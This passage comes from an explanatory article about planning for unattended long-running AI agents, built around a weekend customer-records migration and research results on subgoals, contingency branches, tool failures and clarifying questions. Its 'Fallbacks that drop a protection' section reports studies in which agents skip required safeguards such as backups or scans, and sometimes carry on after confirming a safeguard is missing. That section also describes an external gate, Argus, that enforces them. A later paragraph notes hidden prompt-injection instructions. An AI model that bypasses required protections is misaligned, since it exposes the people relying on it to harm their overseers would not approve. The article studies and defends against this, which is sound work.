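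The same could happen in the records migration. While exporting the old records, a worker might find that one code marks customers who have asked never to receive email. If it reports only that the export is complete, the worker that sends the password email won't get this information. A single agent would have seen the code, although it might have lost track of it 180 steps later.

### Fewer wrong answers, more missing ones

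Li and colleagues compared their design with three others. The first, ReAct, is widely used and alternates between reasoning and acting without a fixed plan. The second writes one plan at the start and never changes it. The third, Plan-and-Act, plans ahead but revises the whole plan when something goes wrong.

One test consisted of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each agent could take at most 30 steps. The researchers published the share of questions answered correctly and the share of delivered answers that were correct. Together, these give the following counts:

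| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2: right | Wrong | No answer | GPT-4o: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72 | 26 | 2 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| One fixed plan | 55 | 18 | 27 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Plan-and-Act | 57 | 10 | 33 | 48 | 11 | 41 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | 73 | 12 | 15 | 69 | 15 | 16 |

Task-Decoupled Planning gave about as many right answers as ReAct but only about half as many wrong ones. It gave no answer in the remaining cases. These counts suggest its better answers come partly from selective answering, although Li and colleagues say they don't.

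That could still help a supervisor, who can spot a missing answer immediately but has to check whether a given answer is wrong. However, an agent that runs out of steps hasn't necessarily recognised that it was unsure. With a higher step limit, it might have given wrong answers in some of these cases. Also, a language model judged which answers were correct.

Task-Decoupled Planning showed little advantage over ReAct in the other two tests. On 100 simulated science experiments, it scored 56 points to ReAct's 58 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 53 to 51 with GPT-4o. On 120 travel requests, it produced one plan that met every requirement with DeepSeek-V3.2 and none with GPT-4o. No other method produced more than three such plans. A travel plan's requirements connect all the subgoals, and neither separate contexts nor a single long one was enough to meet them.

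Li and colleagues also report that their design uses up to 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act, counting only the tokens that the models write. Models also have to read their context before each action, and in this design the planner assesses the worker's progress after every action. The total saving may therefore be much smaller, and the comparison with Plan-and-Act doesn't show whether the design costs less than ReAct.

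### What workers need to share

*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage in simulated households. A typical task was to put a wine and a juice on the coffee table without knowing which room the drinks were in. An agent that found its task too complex could split it into subgoals and create a new agent for each. It also chose whether the new agents would work through the subgoals in a sequence where every one had to succeed, try them as alternatives until one succeeded, or pursue them independently.

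The researchers compared this tree of agents with ReAct on 100 tasks. They also varied two kinds of memory. One supplied examples from earlier successful runs, and the other recorded where the agents had seen each object. With two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the success rates were:

| Memory | 7B: ReAct | 7B: tree | 72B: ReAct | 72B: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 13% | 31% |
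| Record of locations | 6% | 1% | 18% | 47% |
| Examples | 10% | 18% | 26% | 48% |
| Both | 13% | 37% | 31% | 61% |

With both kinds of memory, the larger model's success rate rose from 31% to 61%. Without any memory, the tree still helped the larger model but made the smaller one perform worse. Choi and colleagues think the smaller model couldn't follow the more complicated example in its instructions.

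The tree did much worse without the record of locations, which let its agents share what they had seen. With Llama 3.1 70B and examples, it succeeded on 58% of tasks with the record and 32% without it, hardly more than ReAct's 30%. The record raised ReAct's success rate only to 33%, probably because a single agent already has its earlier observations in its history. In the tree, an agent looking for the juice wouldn't know without the record that another agent had seen it in the fridge.

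The larger gain didn't appear with every model. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the tree's success rate was 49% with or without the record. The record also covered only one kind of fact, which the researchers had chosen in advance. A shared record for the migration is harder to design, because nobody knows on Friday which details a later worker will need. Requiring every worker to report exceptions and assumptions might help, but these researchers didn't test that.

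Dividing the task into a sequence accounted for only part of the benefit. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 33% of tasks with ReAct, 36% when the tree could use only sequences, and 58% when agents could also try alternatives. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rates were 31%, 46% and 61%. This agrees with the earlier calculation that splitting a task does little for reliability unless the agent can also recover from a failed part.

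The tree's rule for independent subgoals would be unsafe in many jobs because it counts a group of subgoals as successful if most of them succeed. For example, the records agent could switch over the website and send the password emails, fail to switch billing, and still report that the group had succeeded.

The tree was also slower. On 19 tasks that both methods solved with Llama 3.1 70B, it took an average of 199 seconds and 75 steps, compared with 109 seconds and 60 steps for ReAct. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps, but by their figures each step also took about 45% longer.

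### Good plans that agents fail to carry out

The Qwen 2.5 72B tree failed 39 tasks. The researchers traced only four of these failures to missing or wrong subgoals, so a better list of subgoals would have prevented few of them. Another 13 came from poor searching, 12 from mistakes in carrying out actions (such as confusing two objects), and 10 from instructions that were too vague.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this more directly by giving agents plans based on human experts' annotations. The agents had to complete 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%.

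GPT-5-nano often seemed not to understand what its actions had done. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it opened directly led nowhere. It also repeated actions that had already failed.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. This is plausible for the small models they tested, but planning and execution are hard to separate. The human plans had about three subgoals each, while GPT-5-nano's had four to six. When the model failed at a subgoal and split it, it could usually carry out the smaller pieces. The human plans may therefore have been too coarse for a weak model, even if they were detailed enough for a person.

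The form of the plan also mattered. GPT-5-nano wrote one set of plans in ordinary language and another in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that states the conditions and effects of each action. The PDDL plans were shorter and contained fewer steps that were missing from the human plans. Agents carried them out almost as successfully as the human plans.

One round of replanning substantially increased success, although the new plans resembled the human plans less than the originals did. By then the agent had explored the website and could plan for the pages it had found. The original plans may therefore have failed partly because the planner lacked information that only a worker could collect.

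These results depend heavily on GPT-5-nano, which chose actions, decided whether each subgoal was complete, and judged whether the whole task had succeeded, including for the other two models. The researchers checked only some of its judgements by hand.

### A checklist for a single agent

An agent can also use subgoals without separate workers. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals while it worked on websites. Before acting, the model reviewed its history to work out which subgoals it had reached, whether it had finished the current one, and what to do next.

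They tried this because agents often got stuck. In 42% to 49% of the failures they examined, depending on the model, the agent kept repeating the same actions partway through the task. The checklist raised the number of tasks Gemini completed from 38 of 165 (23.0%) to 53 (32.1%). Its success rate on tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, rose from 30% to 50%, but on a simulated version of the discussion site Reddit its successes fell from six to five.

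These gains can't have come from separate contexts, since there was only one agent. They also don't show whether separate workers would have done better, because the researchers didn't test them on the same tasks. The household and question-answering studies changed the contexts, the plan and the checks together, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from each.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues also examined whether completing every subgoal means completing the task. Gemini wrote and checked the subgoals for runs by a smaller model. The smaller model completed the task in 79% of the runs in which it completed every subgoal. In 40% of the successful runs, it skipped at least one subgoal, for instance because it found another route.

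A manager who relied on such a checklist would therefore accept some failed runs and reject some good ones. The number of completed subgoals was more useful as a measure of progress, because agents that had completed more of them were more likely to succeed. That number could help the manager decide on Saturday evening whether to look at a run, but she would still need to test the result on Monday.

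### How often to plan and how finely to split

Step-by-step planning uses many tokens because the model reasons afresh before every action. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Naoki Otani and colleagues that compared it with planning the whole task at once and replanning only when needed. On tasks that involved calling tools to retrieve and process data, full plans were as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to a half as many tokens.

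Agents that plan everything in advance don't always do better. Plan-and-Act also wrote a full plan and revised it when needed, yet it answered far fewer HotpotQA questions correctly than ReAct. The tasks may explain why the results differ. An agent that queries a familiar database can predict what each tool will return, while an agent searching Wikipedia often doesn't know which page it needs until it has read another. How an agent replans may matter too, since Plan-and-Act reconsidered the whole plan after a local problem.

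In the migration, the agent could probably plan the export and field matching in full. It could wait to plan how to merge duplicates until it had seen how many customers lacked a reliable number.

Splitting a task into more pieces isn't always better. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that elaborate decomposition can give a worker guidance that doesn't fit what it encounters. Aghzal and colleagues found that agents sometimes did worse after splitting a subgoal that was already small. Each extra piece also adds a handoff where details can get lost.

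Very small pieces do have one advantage, which is that several workers can attempt the same piece and vote. Suppose three workers each carry out a step of the migration with a 1% chance of error, and the harness accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 200 steps without an error rises from 13% to 94%. The migration costs three times as much, but the workers can run at the same time.

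In this model, enough votes make even extremely long runs possible. Over a million steps, three votes per step would still leave about 300 errors on average, but nine would give a 99% chance of no errors.

Voting works best when each step has one correct answer that the harness can compare across workers. Converting a date meets this condition if the workers know the format. Voting is less suited to deciding how to treat customers who share a name and address, because three workers might propose three reasonable rules. The workers' errors also have to be independent. If all nine misread the old system's dates as day-first, they will vote unanimously for the wrong date. Someone also has to divide the task into the right steps before the workers can vote on them.

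### Two days of unattended work at Monks

Companies have reported much longer runs than any in these tests. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, the advertising and technology company's chief AI and revenue officer, said that coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". Most of this work was on the company's own software.

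On projects that last several days, people write the software requirements before the run. The agents then divide the work among themselves, test their code against those requirements and review each other's work. This arrangement resembles the planner and worker designs, except that agents also check the work.

The claim of no mistakes is very strong. If the agents took one consequential step every six minutes, as in the migration, a 48-hour run would contain 480 steps. To have a 90% chance of finishing with no lasting errors, they could leave an error uncorrected in only about one of every 4,600 steps. Testing and mutual review could make this possible, but Digiday gives no count of errors and doesn't say how anyone looked for them. It also reports no comparison with a single agent given the same requirements, a team of developers or any other control group. The account comes from an executive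 of the company, who may have had the most successful runs in mind.

Tests against the requirements also can't reveal a requirement that people forgot to write. If the agents share a misunderstanding of the requirements, their reviews may not reveal it either. Both problems might go unnoticed during the 48 hours.

Agents have no such tests in the company's creative work. According to ter Haar, they can produce 50 ideas in ten minutes, and most are usable when the task is conventional. When staff ask for something bolder, perhaps five are acceptable, and finding them can take so long that it isn't worth the effort. Although the agents save time producing ideas, experts have to spend more time choosing among them.

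Monks is now extending the arrangement to social media and performance marketing, where agents will respond to trends, comments and underperforming posts. Engagement data will replace the software requirements, but it is a weaker check because a post can attract a lot of attention and still make a claim the client never approved.

### Whether stronger models need a hand-built hierarchy

Until a few months before the interview, developers at Monks had to write detailed instructions for how agents should divide tasks and pass work to each other. Ter Haar says current models don't need these instructions because they "spin up their own agentic setup". If so, the agents still use a hierarchy, but the model designs it during the run.

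In the household tests, too, the model decided when to split a task, although the researchers had built the means for doing so. Among the models tested, larger ones gained more from the tree than smaller ones. With both kinds of memory, the gain was 25 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 14 for the 8B version. These models date from 2024, however, and a more capable model that solves nearly all such tasks alone would have little left to gain.

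Training can also replace part of the harness. Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, by rewarding it for progress towards subgoals. It then completed 43.0% of the web tasks, compared with 35.1% when trained with an earlier method that didn't reward such progress. It also did better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with its checklist, though Gemini had no training on this kind of task.

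So a hierarchy that developers wrote for an older model may well be unnecessary for a newer one, or even hinder it. Developers could test this by giving one strong model the same tasks and budget twice, once with their hierarchy and once free to organise its own work. None of the studies above made that comparison.

Developers might want to set the upper level of the plan in advance even if the model doesn't need it. If the records agent chooses its subgoals during the night, the manager can't check them on Friday evening. She could specify the ten subgoals and the conditions for accepting each, then let the agent decide how many workers to use and how to divide the work among them.

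## Contingency plans and fallbacks

Suppose the manager has corrected the plan so that billing moves before the website, and the first five subgoals of the migration have gone well. At four on Saturday morning, the agent starts loading the remaining records, but the new system's bulk import doesn't respond. The manager is asleep. The agent could enter the records one at a time, as staff would, but this would take ten hours instead of two.

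### Five responses to one failure

| Response | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that works whatever happens | Enters the records one at a time from the start, without using the bulk import | Takes eight extra hours even when the bulk import works |
| A conditional plan | Uses the bulk import, but switches to single entry if the import is down | Somebody has to prepare the branch on Friday |
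| Retrying | Tries the bulk import again every ten minutes | Never succeeds if the import stays down |
| Replanning | Looks for another route once the import has failed | Nobody has checked the new plan |
| Stopping safely | Leaves the website and billing on the old system, keeps both sets of records and notes how far it got | The job is unfinished on Monday |

Single entry is a fallback, an alternative that the agent can carry out itself. It becomes part of a contingency plan if somebody decides before the run that the agent will use it when the import fails. Waking the manager instead is escalation, which takes up her time in the middle of the night.

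An agent can combine these responses, for example by retrying for half an hour, then switching to single entry, and stopping if that fails too. Replanning is the most flexible response because nobody has to foresee the failure, but the new plan can be based on the same false belief that caused it.

Stopping also needs planning, because it is safer at some points than at others. Before the agent has switched anything over, it can stop without disrupting the business. Between the billing switch and the website switch, new orders reach billing only because the agent copies them across. If it stops then, customers who order on Sunday won't get an invoice.

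### Why a plan can't cover every case

If ten things could each go wrong during the weekend, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. Preparing a separate plan for each would take about 340 hours at 20 minutes per plan. The number grows as the planner works, because each alternative route has steps that can also fail.

Most of these combinations are very unlikely, though. If each event has a 5% chance and they are independent, there is a 60% chance that none happens and a 32% chance that exactly one does. A main plan and ten branches, one per event, therefore cover 91% of weekends, and the remaining 1,013 combinations account for the other 9%.

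A planner can start with a single plan and add a few branches where they matter most. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) presents an algorithm that finds the best plan within a fixed limit on the number of branches. For larger problems, planners usually add one branch at a time, which may not produce the best possible plan.

### Just-in-case scheduling for telescopes

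An early example comes from an automatic telescope that observed stars all night with nobody present. *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (Drummond, Bresina and Swanson, 1994) aimed to keep the telescope's schedule from breaking. Each observation had to begin within a set time window, but nobody could predict exactly how long the previous ones would take, because the telescope had to search for each star and centre it. Small delays added up, and if an observation's turn came outside its window, the schedule broke and the telescope stopped.

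Drummond and colleagues used the hour before twilight to prepare alternative schedules for the telescope. Allowing for the longest likely duration of every observation would have kept the telescope waiting for much of the night, and making a new schedule after each break left it idle until the new one was ready.

The program estimated when each observation would start and end, then looked for the point where the schedule was most likely to break. The chance of a break at an observation is the chance that the schedule reaches it, multiplied by the chance that its turn then comes outside its allowed start window. Suppose an observation starts at 9:00 and takes between 8 and 12 minutes, and the next one must begin by 9:11. If all durations in that range are equally likely, the schedule breaks at the second observation a quarter of the time. The program then made a new schedule starting from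 the late finish, attached it as a branch, and looked for the next most likely break.

The researchers tested this on a schedule of 116 observations, using a simulator based on duration measurements from a real telescope. With no branches, the schedule had a 40% chance of lasting the whole night and a 40% chance of breaking 14% of the way through. The first branch removed that early break, but the new route could break 25% of the way through. With ten branches, the schedule ran through 96% of the night on average over 1,000 simulated nights.

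Ten branches were enough because most breaks occurred at a few points in the schedule. The result comes from a single schedule with one kind of uncertainty, which the researchers could measure every night. They didn't prepare branches for clouds or wind, so the telescope had to make a new schedule when the weather broke the old one.

### Why the likeliest failure can be the wrong place to branch

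*Incremental Contingency Planning* (Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, 2003) adapted the telescope method to plan a Mars rover's day, but changed how it chose branches. In one example, a rover has 20 units of energy for two actions, each of which uses between 5 and 15. The plan is most likely to fail during the second action, but a branch there would be useless because the rover would have no energy left. A branch after the first action could send the rover to an easier goal if too little energy remains for the second.

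Dearden and colleagues therefore look for the point where a branch would add the most value. Their method starts with an ordinary plan that assumes every action takes the expected time and energy. For each possible branch point, it simulates the rest of the plan to estimate what the rover will achieve with the resources it may have left. It then estimates what the best alternative from there would achieve, without planning it in full. The planner adds the branch with the largest gain and repeats. Each addition improves the plan, but the final set of branches may not be the best.

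A rover can't simply replan whenever something goes wrong, because its computer is weak and staff on Earth, who can usually send commands only once a day, have to approve risky actions in advance. Some alternatives also need preparation before the failure. If a backup system takes time to warm up, the rover has to switch it on before knowing whether it will be needed.

The records agent has plenty of computing power, but the other two reasons apply to it. The manager can approve a branch on Friday evening, but nobody will look at a new plan at four in the morning. The agent can restore the old records only if it saved a copy before changing them.

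### Three branches for the migration

The manager can choose branches in a similar way. If p is the chance that an event happens, L the loss that the branch would avoid, and c the cost of preparing it, the branch is worth

p × L − c.

L is the difference between what happens with the branch and what the agent would do without it. The table measures losses and costs in hours of the manager's time, using invented figures:

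| Event | Chance | Loss avoided | Cost of preparing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bulk import is down | 30% | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | −0.2 hours |
| The email service stops halfway through the password emails | 10% | 8 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Billing produces wrong invoices after the switch | 5% | 40 hours | 1 hour | 1.0 hours |

The import is the step most likely to fail, but the agent would probably think of single entry by itself, so a branch would save the manager only an hour of checking an improvised load. With the email branch, the agent continues from a list of customers it has already written to. Without it, the agent might start again and send thousands of people a second message. In the billing branch, the agent holds the invoices and moves billing back to the old system, since wrong invoices could otherwise go out until Monday.

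The manager should therefore prepare the billing branch first and then recalculate. If the agent moves billing back, it won't reach the password emails that weekend, so the chance of trouble with the emails falls from 10% to 9.5%. The email branch is then worth 0.26 hours, which still justifies the half-hour of preparation.

The results depend on guessed probabilities. The telescope's operators had records of how long each observation took, but a company that moves its customer records once has no such data. The manager can instead calculate how likely an event must be for its branch to be worth including. For billing, that threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the manager may find it easier to judge whether the risk is above that than to estimate it exactly.

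The formula also holds only if the agent notices the event. If it recognises wrong invoices only 60% of the time, the billing branch is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 − 1 = 0.2 hours. Each branch therefore needs a definite trigger, such as a test order whose invoice shows the wrong amount.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. The program received goals, planned how to reach them, carried out the plans and diagnosed faults. When engineers simulated equipment failures, it used several of the responses described above. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped working, identified a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to another control mode when a thruster wouldn't fire.

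The unplanned fault was in Remote Agent itself. On the second day, a timing error left two parts of the program waiting for each other, and Remote Agent failed to turn off the engine as planned. The error hadn't appeared in tests on the ground. Controllers stopped the experiment, and a few days later Remote Agent completed its remaining goals in a shorter run.

Its ability to plan and diagnose couldn't help, because the part that carried out plans had stopped. The controllers could intervene because they didn't depend on that part. A records agent can freeze in the same way, so an instruction to "stop safely if anything goes wrong" isn't enough. A separate program should be able to stop the run if the agent makes no progress for, say, an hour.

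### When a function disappears

Language models can suggest alternatives themselves, so nobody has to write down every fallback. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager et al., 2025) tested how well they do this. Agents had to answer 830 questions about databases by searching a library of 4,450 functions and calling the right ones. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In one of the two conditions compared, the researchers disabled the first suitable function an agent tried. The agent then received an error message that the function was unavailable, with an instruction to try another.

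| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model lost more than a third of its correct answers. In 53% to 66% of the failed attempts, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Qwen received only the three functions relevant to the question instead of searching for them, disabling one made little difference. The agents therefore failed largely because they couldn't find an alternative among thousands of functions. This somewhat supports preparing branches, because a branch names the alternative in advance.

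In tests with questions that no available function could answer, Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. A limit on repeated attempts is therefore especially important for models like Qwen 2.5.

The exact figures are probably out of date because these models are from 2024 or early 2025 and the researchers didn't fully test models that reason before answering.

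### Open and silent failures

Newer models also have trouble with tool failures, especially those that produce no error message. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tasks with simulated tools for travel, shopping, office work and similar jobs. Failures were either open, returning an error message, or silent, returning a result in the right format but with wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. They were also either passing, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool.

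An agent counted as having recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. When the instructions warned agents that tools might fail, the average recovery rates were:

| | Passing failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Tool failures are easiest to handle when they are visible and temporary, because the agent only has to try again. If the tool stays broken, the agent has to find a substitute or recognise that there is none. When a failure is silent, the agent must first notice it, but most agents simply used the wrong result.

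The warning made a large difference to some models. It advised agents to check whether results made sense, mentioned that other tools might do the same job, and told them to stop and report if nothing worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when no tool failed. When tools failed visibly and temporarily, it completed 49% without the warning and 76% with it. When they failed silently and permanently, it completed 6% without the warning and 25% with it. Such a warning is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one, but it won't make an agent reliable.

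Agents recovered best when a failed tool had a direct substitute. They did worse when they had to replace several steps at once or when a task had several branches that could fail. For the migration, this suggests choosing fallbacks that replace only one step of the plan. Single entry does this, because the later subgoals are the same whichever way the records arrive.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A model with ten times as many parameters completed about 18 percentage points more tasks when nothing failed, but its recovery rate was only about 5 points higher. They conclude that recovering from failures is a separate ability that larger models don't automatically gain. The evidence for this trend is weak because there were only six models, and they came from different developers and also differed in how they were trained.

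The tasks were short, with at most 25 agent steps, and an attentive reader could find the errors in the silent failures. Some real silent failures, such as a swapped day and month, are harder to notice. A contingency branch that waits for an error message will never start after a silent failure, so the acceptance conditions in the migration plan are better triggers.

### When troubles accumulate

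In a long run, a second problem may also arise before the agent has solved the first. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, examined this in simulated healthcare work, such as registering emergency patients or monitoring a sleeping patient overnight. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 five times each on twelve tasks, for a total of 120 runs. In each run they introduced three rounds of problems with equipment, patients and staffing, and asked the agent after each round what it would do.

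After the first round, 104 of the 120 action plans contained a fallback that kept the original task going, but after the third, only 31 did. By then, the core of the task depended on a person's action or decision in 88 plans, compared with none after the first round.

The researchers deliberately made each round harder and removed ways to recover, so turning to a person may have been the right decision. They also collected only written plans, not actions. Still, the result shows a limit of fallbacks for unattended work. In the migration, single entry solves the import problem, but if it also fails, the manager's prepared options may run out while she is still asleep.

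### Branches written into the plan

A manager can put a branch in the agent's instructions, but after 150 steps the agent may forget it or decide to do something else. Writing the branch into a plan that the harness enforces is more reliable.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a suitable design in which a planner writes the whole plan before the agent uses any tools, and an executor then carries it out step by step. The plan is structured and machine-readable, and each step can name the task and the tool it requires. A person or another program can check the plan before it starts, and the executor must wait for human approval before any critical or irreversible action.

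A step in such a plan can also include its own branch. For loading the remaining records, it might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Load the remaining records |
| Tool | Bulk import |
| Accept if | The totals agree with the merged export |
| If the tool is unavailable | Retry three times, then use single entry |
| If the totals still disagree | Stop before switching billing |

The harness can count the retries and compare the totals without calling a model. The manager can read the fallback on Friday and reject it if she sees a problem.

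Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tools it needs for the current step. The harness would then unlock the single-entry tool only after the import failed, and the agent couldn't improvise with a tool nobody had considered.

They also argue that fixing the plan early protects against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files. These instructions may corrupt the data an agent handles, but they can't add an action to the plan. Replanning weakens this protection if the planner reads the same text before writing a new plan. A fallback written in advance avoids that risk, but it covers only the failures that somebody foresaw.

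### Fallbacks that drop a protection

Suppose the agent switches to single entry at half past four and finishes loading at half past two in the afternoon, and the totals agree. The manager had turned off automatic messages for the bulk import, but the new system sends a welcome email whenever somebody enters a customer by hand. By the time she looks, every remaining customer has received one. The fallback reached the same goal as the original route but lacked one of its protections.

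Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often agents lose protections in this way. Seven models did tasks that each required a protection before a sensitive step, such as copying a file before changing it, running a scan before an upload, or checking access before a database query. In some runs, the service that provided the protection failed temporarily. The researchers checked what had happened using the files, uploads and queries themselves, not the agents' reports.

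When the protective service failed, agents then lost a protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When failures were random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because fewer of those failures affected a service the agent was using. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a manager who checked only the result would not have noticed the lost protection.

But agents also lost a protection in 84 of the 251 runs (33.5%) where nothing failed. In 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective service, GPT-4.1 mini skipped the required step from the outset, so few of its runs had a protection left to lose during recovery. DeepSeek Flash kept the protections in all 36 of its runs. Recovery therefore accounts for only some of the lost protections, and its share depends heavily on the model. Several of the seven models were from 2024 and 2025.

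Telling agents about the failure more clearly didn't solve the problem. In another experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues gave some agents a signed record they could use to verify whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, an agent checked the record, learned the protection was missing, and carried on anyway.

The Argus system attaches each protection to the action it protects, whichever route the agent takes. People specify what must be true before a sensitive action. A program outside the agent tracks the evidence that these conditions are met, which applies only to the current version of a file or record. If the agent proposes a new route, the program can try it on a copy first. It checks the conditions again immediately before each sensitive action and blocks the action if any isn't met.

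This allows different methods but rules out those that only look equivalent. For example, an agent may use another copying tool if the backup service fails. But it can't change the file before copying it, since the copy would no longer contain the original.

Ma and colleagues tested Argus with four models in 864 runs, a third of them without it. All 97 losses of protection happened in the runs without Argus. The researchers point out that a gate covering every route should produce this result, so the result doesn't prove that Argus would cover every route in real use.

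Blocking unsafe actions alone left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the system only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also explained what was missing and how to provide it. For DeepSeek Flash, the number of tasks completed with all protections rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less. Agents carried out only 21 plans that the system had tested on a copy, so most of the improvement probably came from the explanations.

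Permissions can also change during a run. In 112 scripted tests, the researchers withdrew or altered an authorisation after the system had approved a plan. The basic version of Argus let every outdated action through, while a version that rechecked the authorisation just before acting blocked them all. The manager would need the second version if, on Saturday afternoon, she withdrew the agent's permission to send emails.

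Argus covers only actions that pass through its gate, and someone has to specify the conditions. The manager could require that no customer receives an email before the password message, and a gate on the agent's email tool would enforce this for every email the agent sends. It wouldn't stop the welcome emails, because the new system sends those itself. She would have to turn them off there or put the gate at the company's mail server.

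## Deciding in advance what to ask a person

Contingency plans cover events that may never happen, but some gaps in a plan are certain to come up. In the records migration, the agent has to mark every customer as private or business, because the new system prints different invoices for each group. The old system doesn't record this. Most customers are easy to sort, but 400 are self-employed people who order under their own names, and the manager's instructions don't mention them.

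This is an anticipated decision, meaning a choice that the task will require, the instructions leave open and the agent can foresee. The agent can discover it at six on Friday evening by reading the new system's list of required fields. Otherwise it will discover it at about three on Saturday morning, when the new system rejects part of the trial batch.

The manager can't settle every doubt the agent has. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. If the agent doubts its import script, it needs to test the script rather than ask her. It can also look up some facts, such as how last year's invoices treated self-employed customers.

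### Four ways to handle an open decision

| Treatment | What the agent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before starting | Asks at 6 p.m., before the manager leaves | She may not know the answer yet |
| Ask when it arises | Asks at 3 a.m. | It has to wake her or wait |
| Choose and record the assumption | Marks the 400 customers as private and notes this | It has to redo work if the choice is wrong |
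| Postpone the dependent work | Loads all other customers first | It eventually runs out of other work |

Recording an assumption is different from guessing silently, although both put the same data into the new system. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, therefore uses separate categories for agents that state an assumption before proceeding and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap.

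A useful record includes what the agent assumed, why, and which work depends on it. If the agent lists the 400 customers, it can correct them all in minutes. Without the list, somebody would have to find them again among all the private customers. The record also has to reach the manager in time, because she can't stop Saturday's invoices if she first reads it on Monday.

### When a question is worth its cost

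If p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, C the cost of correcting it later and Q the cost of the question, asking pays when

p × C > Q.

Q includes more than the time it takes to answer. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three downsides of asking: the interruption, the time the work is stopped, and the trust that users lose in an agent that asks too much. They argue that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these downsides.

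Suppose the agent's guess about the 400 customers has a 30% chance of being wrong. The cost of correcting it depends on when the manager finds out. In invented figures, again in hours of her time:

| When she finds out | What the agent has built on the guess | Cost of correcting | 30% of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. Saturday | Part of a trial batch | 0.1 hours | 0.03 hours |
| 8 a.m. Saturday | All customer records and test invoices | 0.5 hours | 0.15 hours |
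| Noon Saturday | The first real invoices | 3 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 9 a.m. Monday | A weekend of real invoices | 10 hours | 3 hours |

A wrong guess gets harder to correct as later work uses it. At three, the agent only has to change one rule and repeat the trial batch. By eight, it also has to correct the loaded records and repeat the tests. Once billing has moved, customers receive wrong invoices that nobody can take back.

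At 6 p.m. on Friday, the manager is at her desk and can answer in six minutes, or 0.1 hours. If she would otherwise not discover a wrong guess until Monday, asking her saves her three hours on average. Because a wrong guess would take ten hours to correct, asking would save time even if the guess had only a 2% chance of being wrong.

**At 3 a.m. on Saturday**, she is asleep. Suppose waking her takes two hours from her, counting lost sleep. If the only alternative were a guess that she would discover on Monday, waking her would still be better, because three hours is more than two.

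But suppose she has agreed to read her messages at nine on Saturday. The agent can then mark the 400 customers as private, record the assumption, continue loading and testing, and hold the billing switch until she answers. A wrong guess would take up only half an hour of her time, so waking her wouldn't be worthwhile even if the guess were certain to be wrong. The switch was due at eight, so the migration loses one of its 43 spare hours, rather than the six it would have lost if the agent had stopped all work at three.

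Asking several questions together also saves the manager time. If she needs ten minutes to refresh her memory of the migration and two minutes for each answer, five separate questions take an hour, but a batch of five takes 20 minutes. The agent should therefore go through the whole plan on Friday and collect its questions before she leaves.

A long batch of questions is itself a burden, so the agent has to choose which ones to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that first looks broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, the method balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than three competing methods did, for all four agents tested.

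### Estimating the chance of a wrong guess

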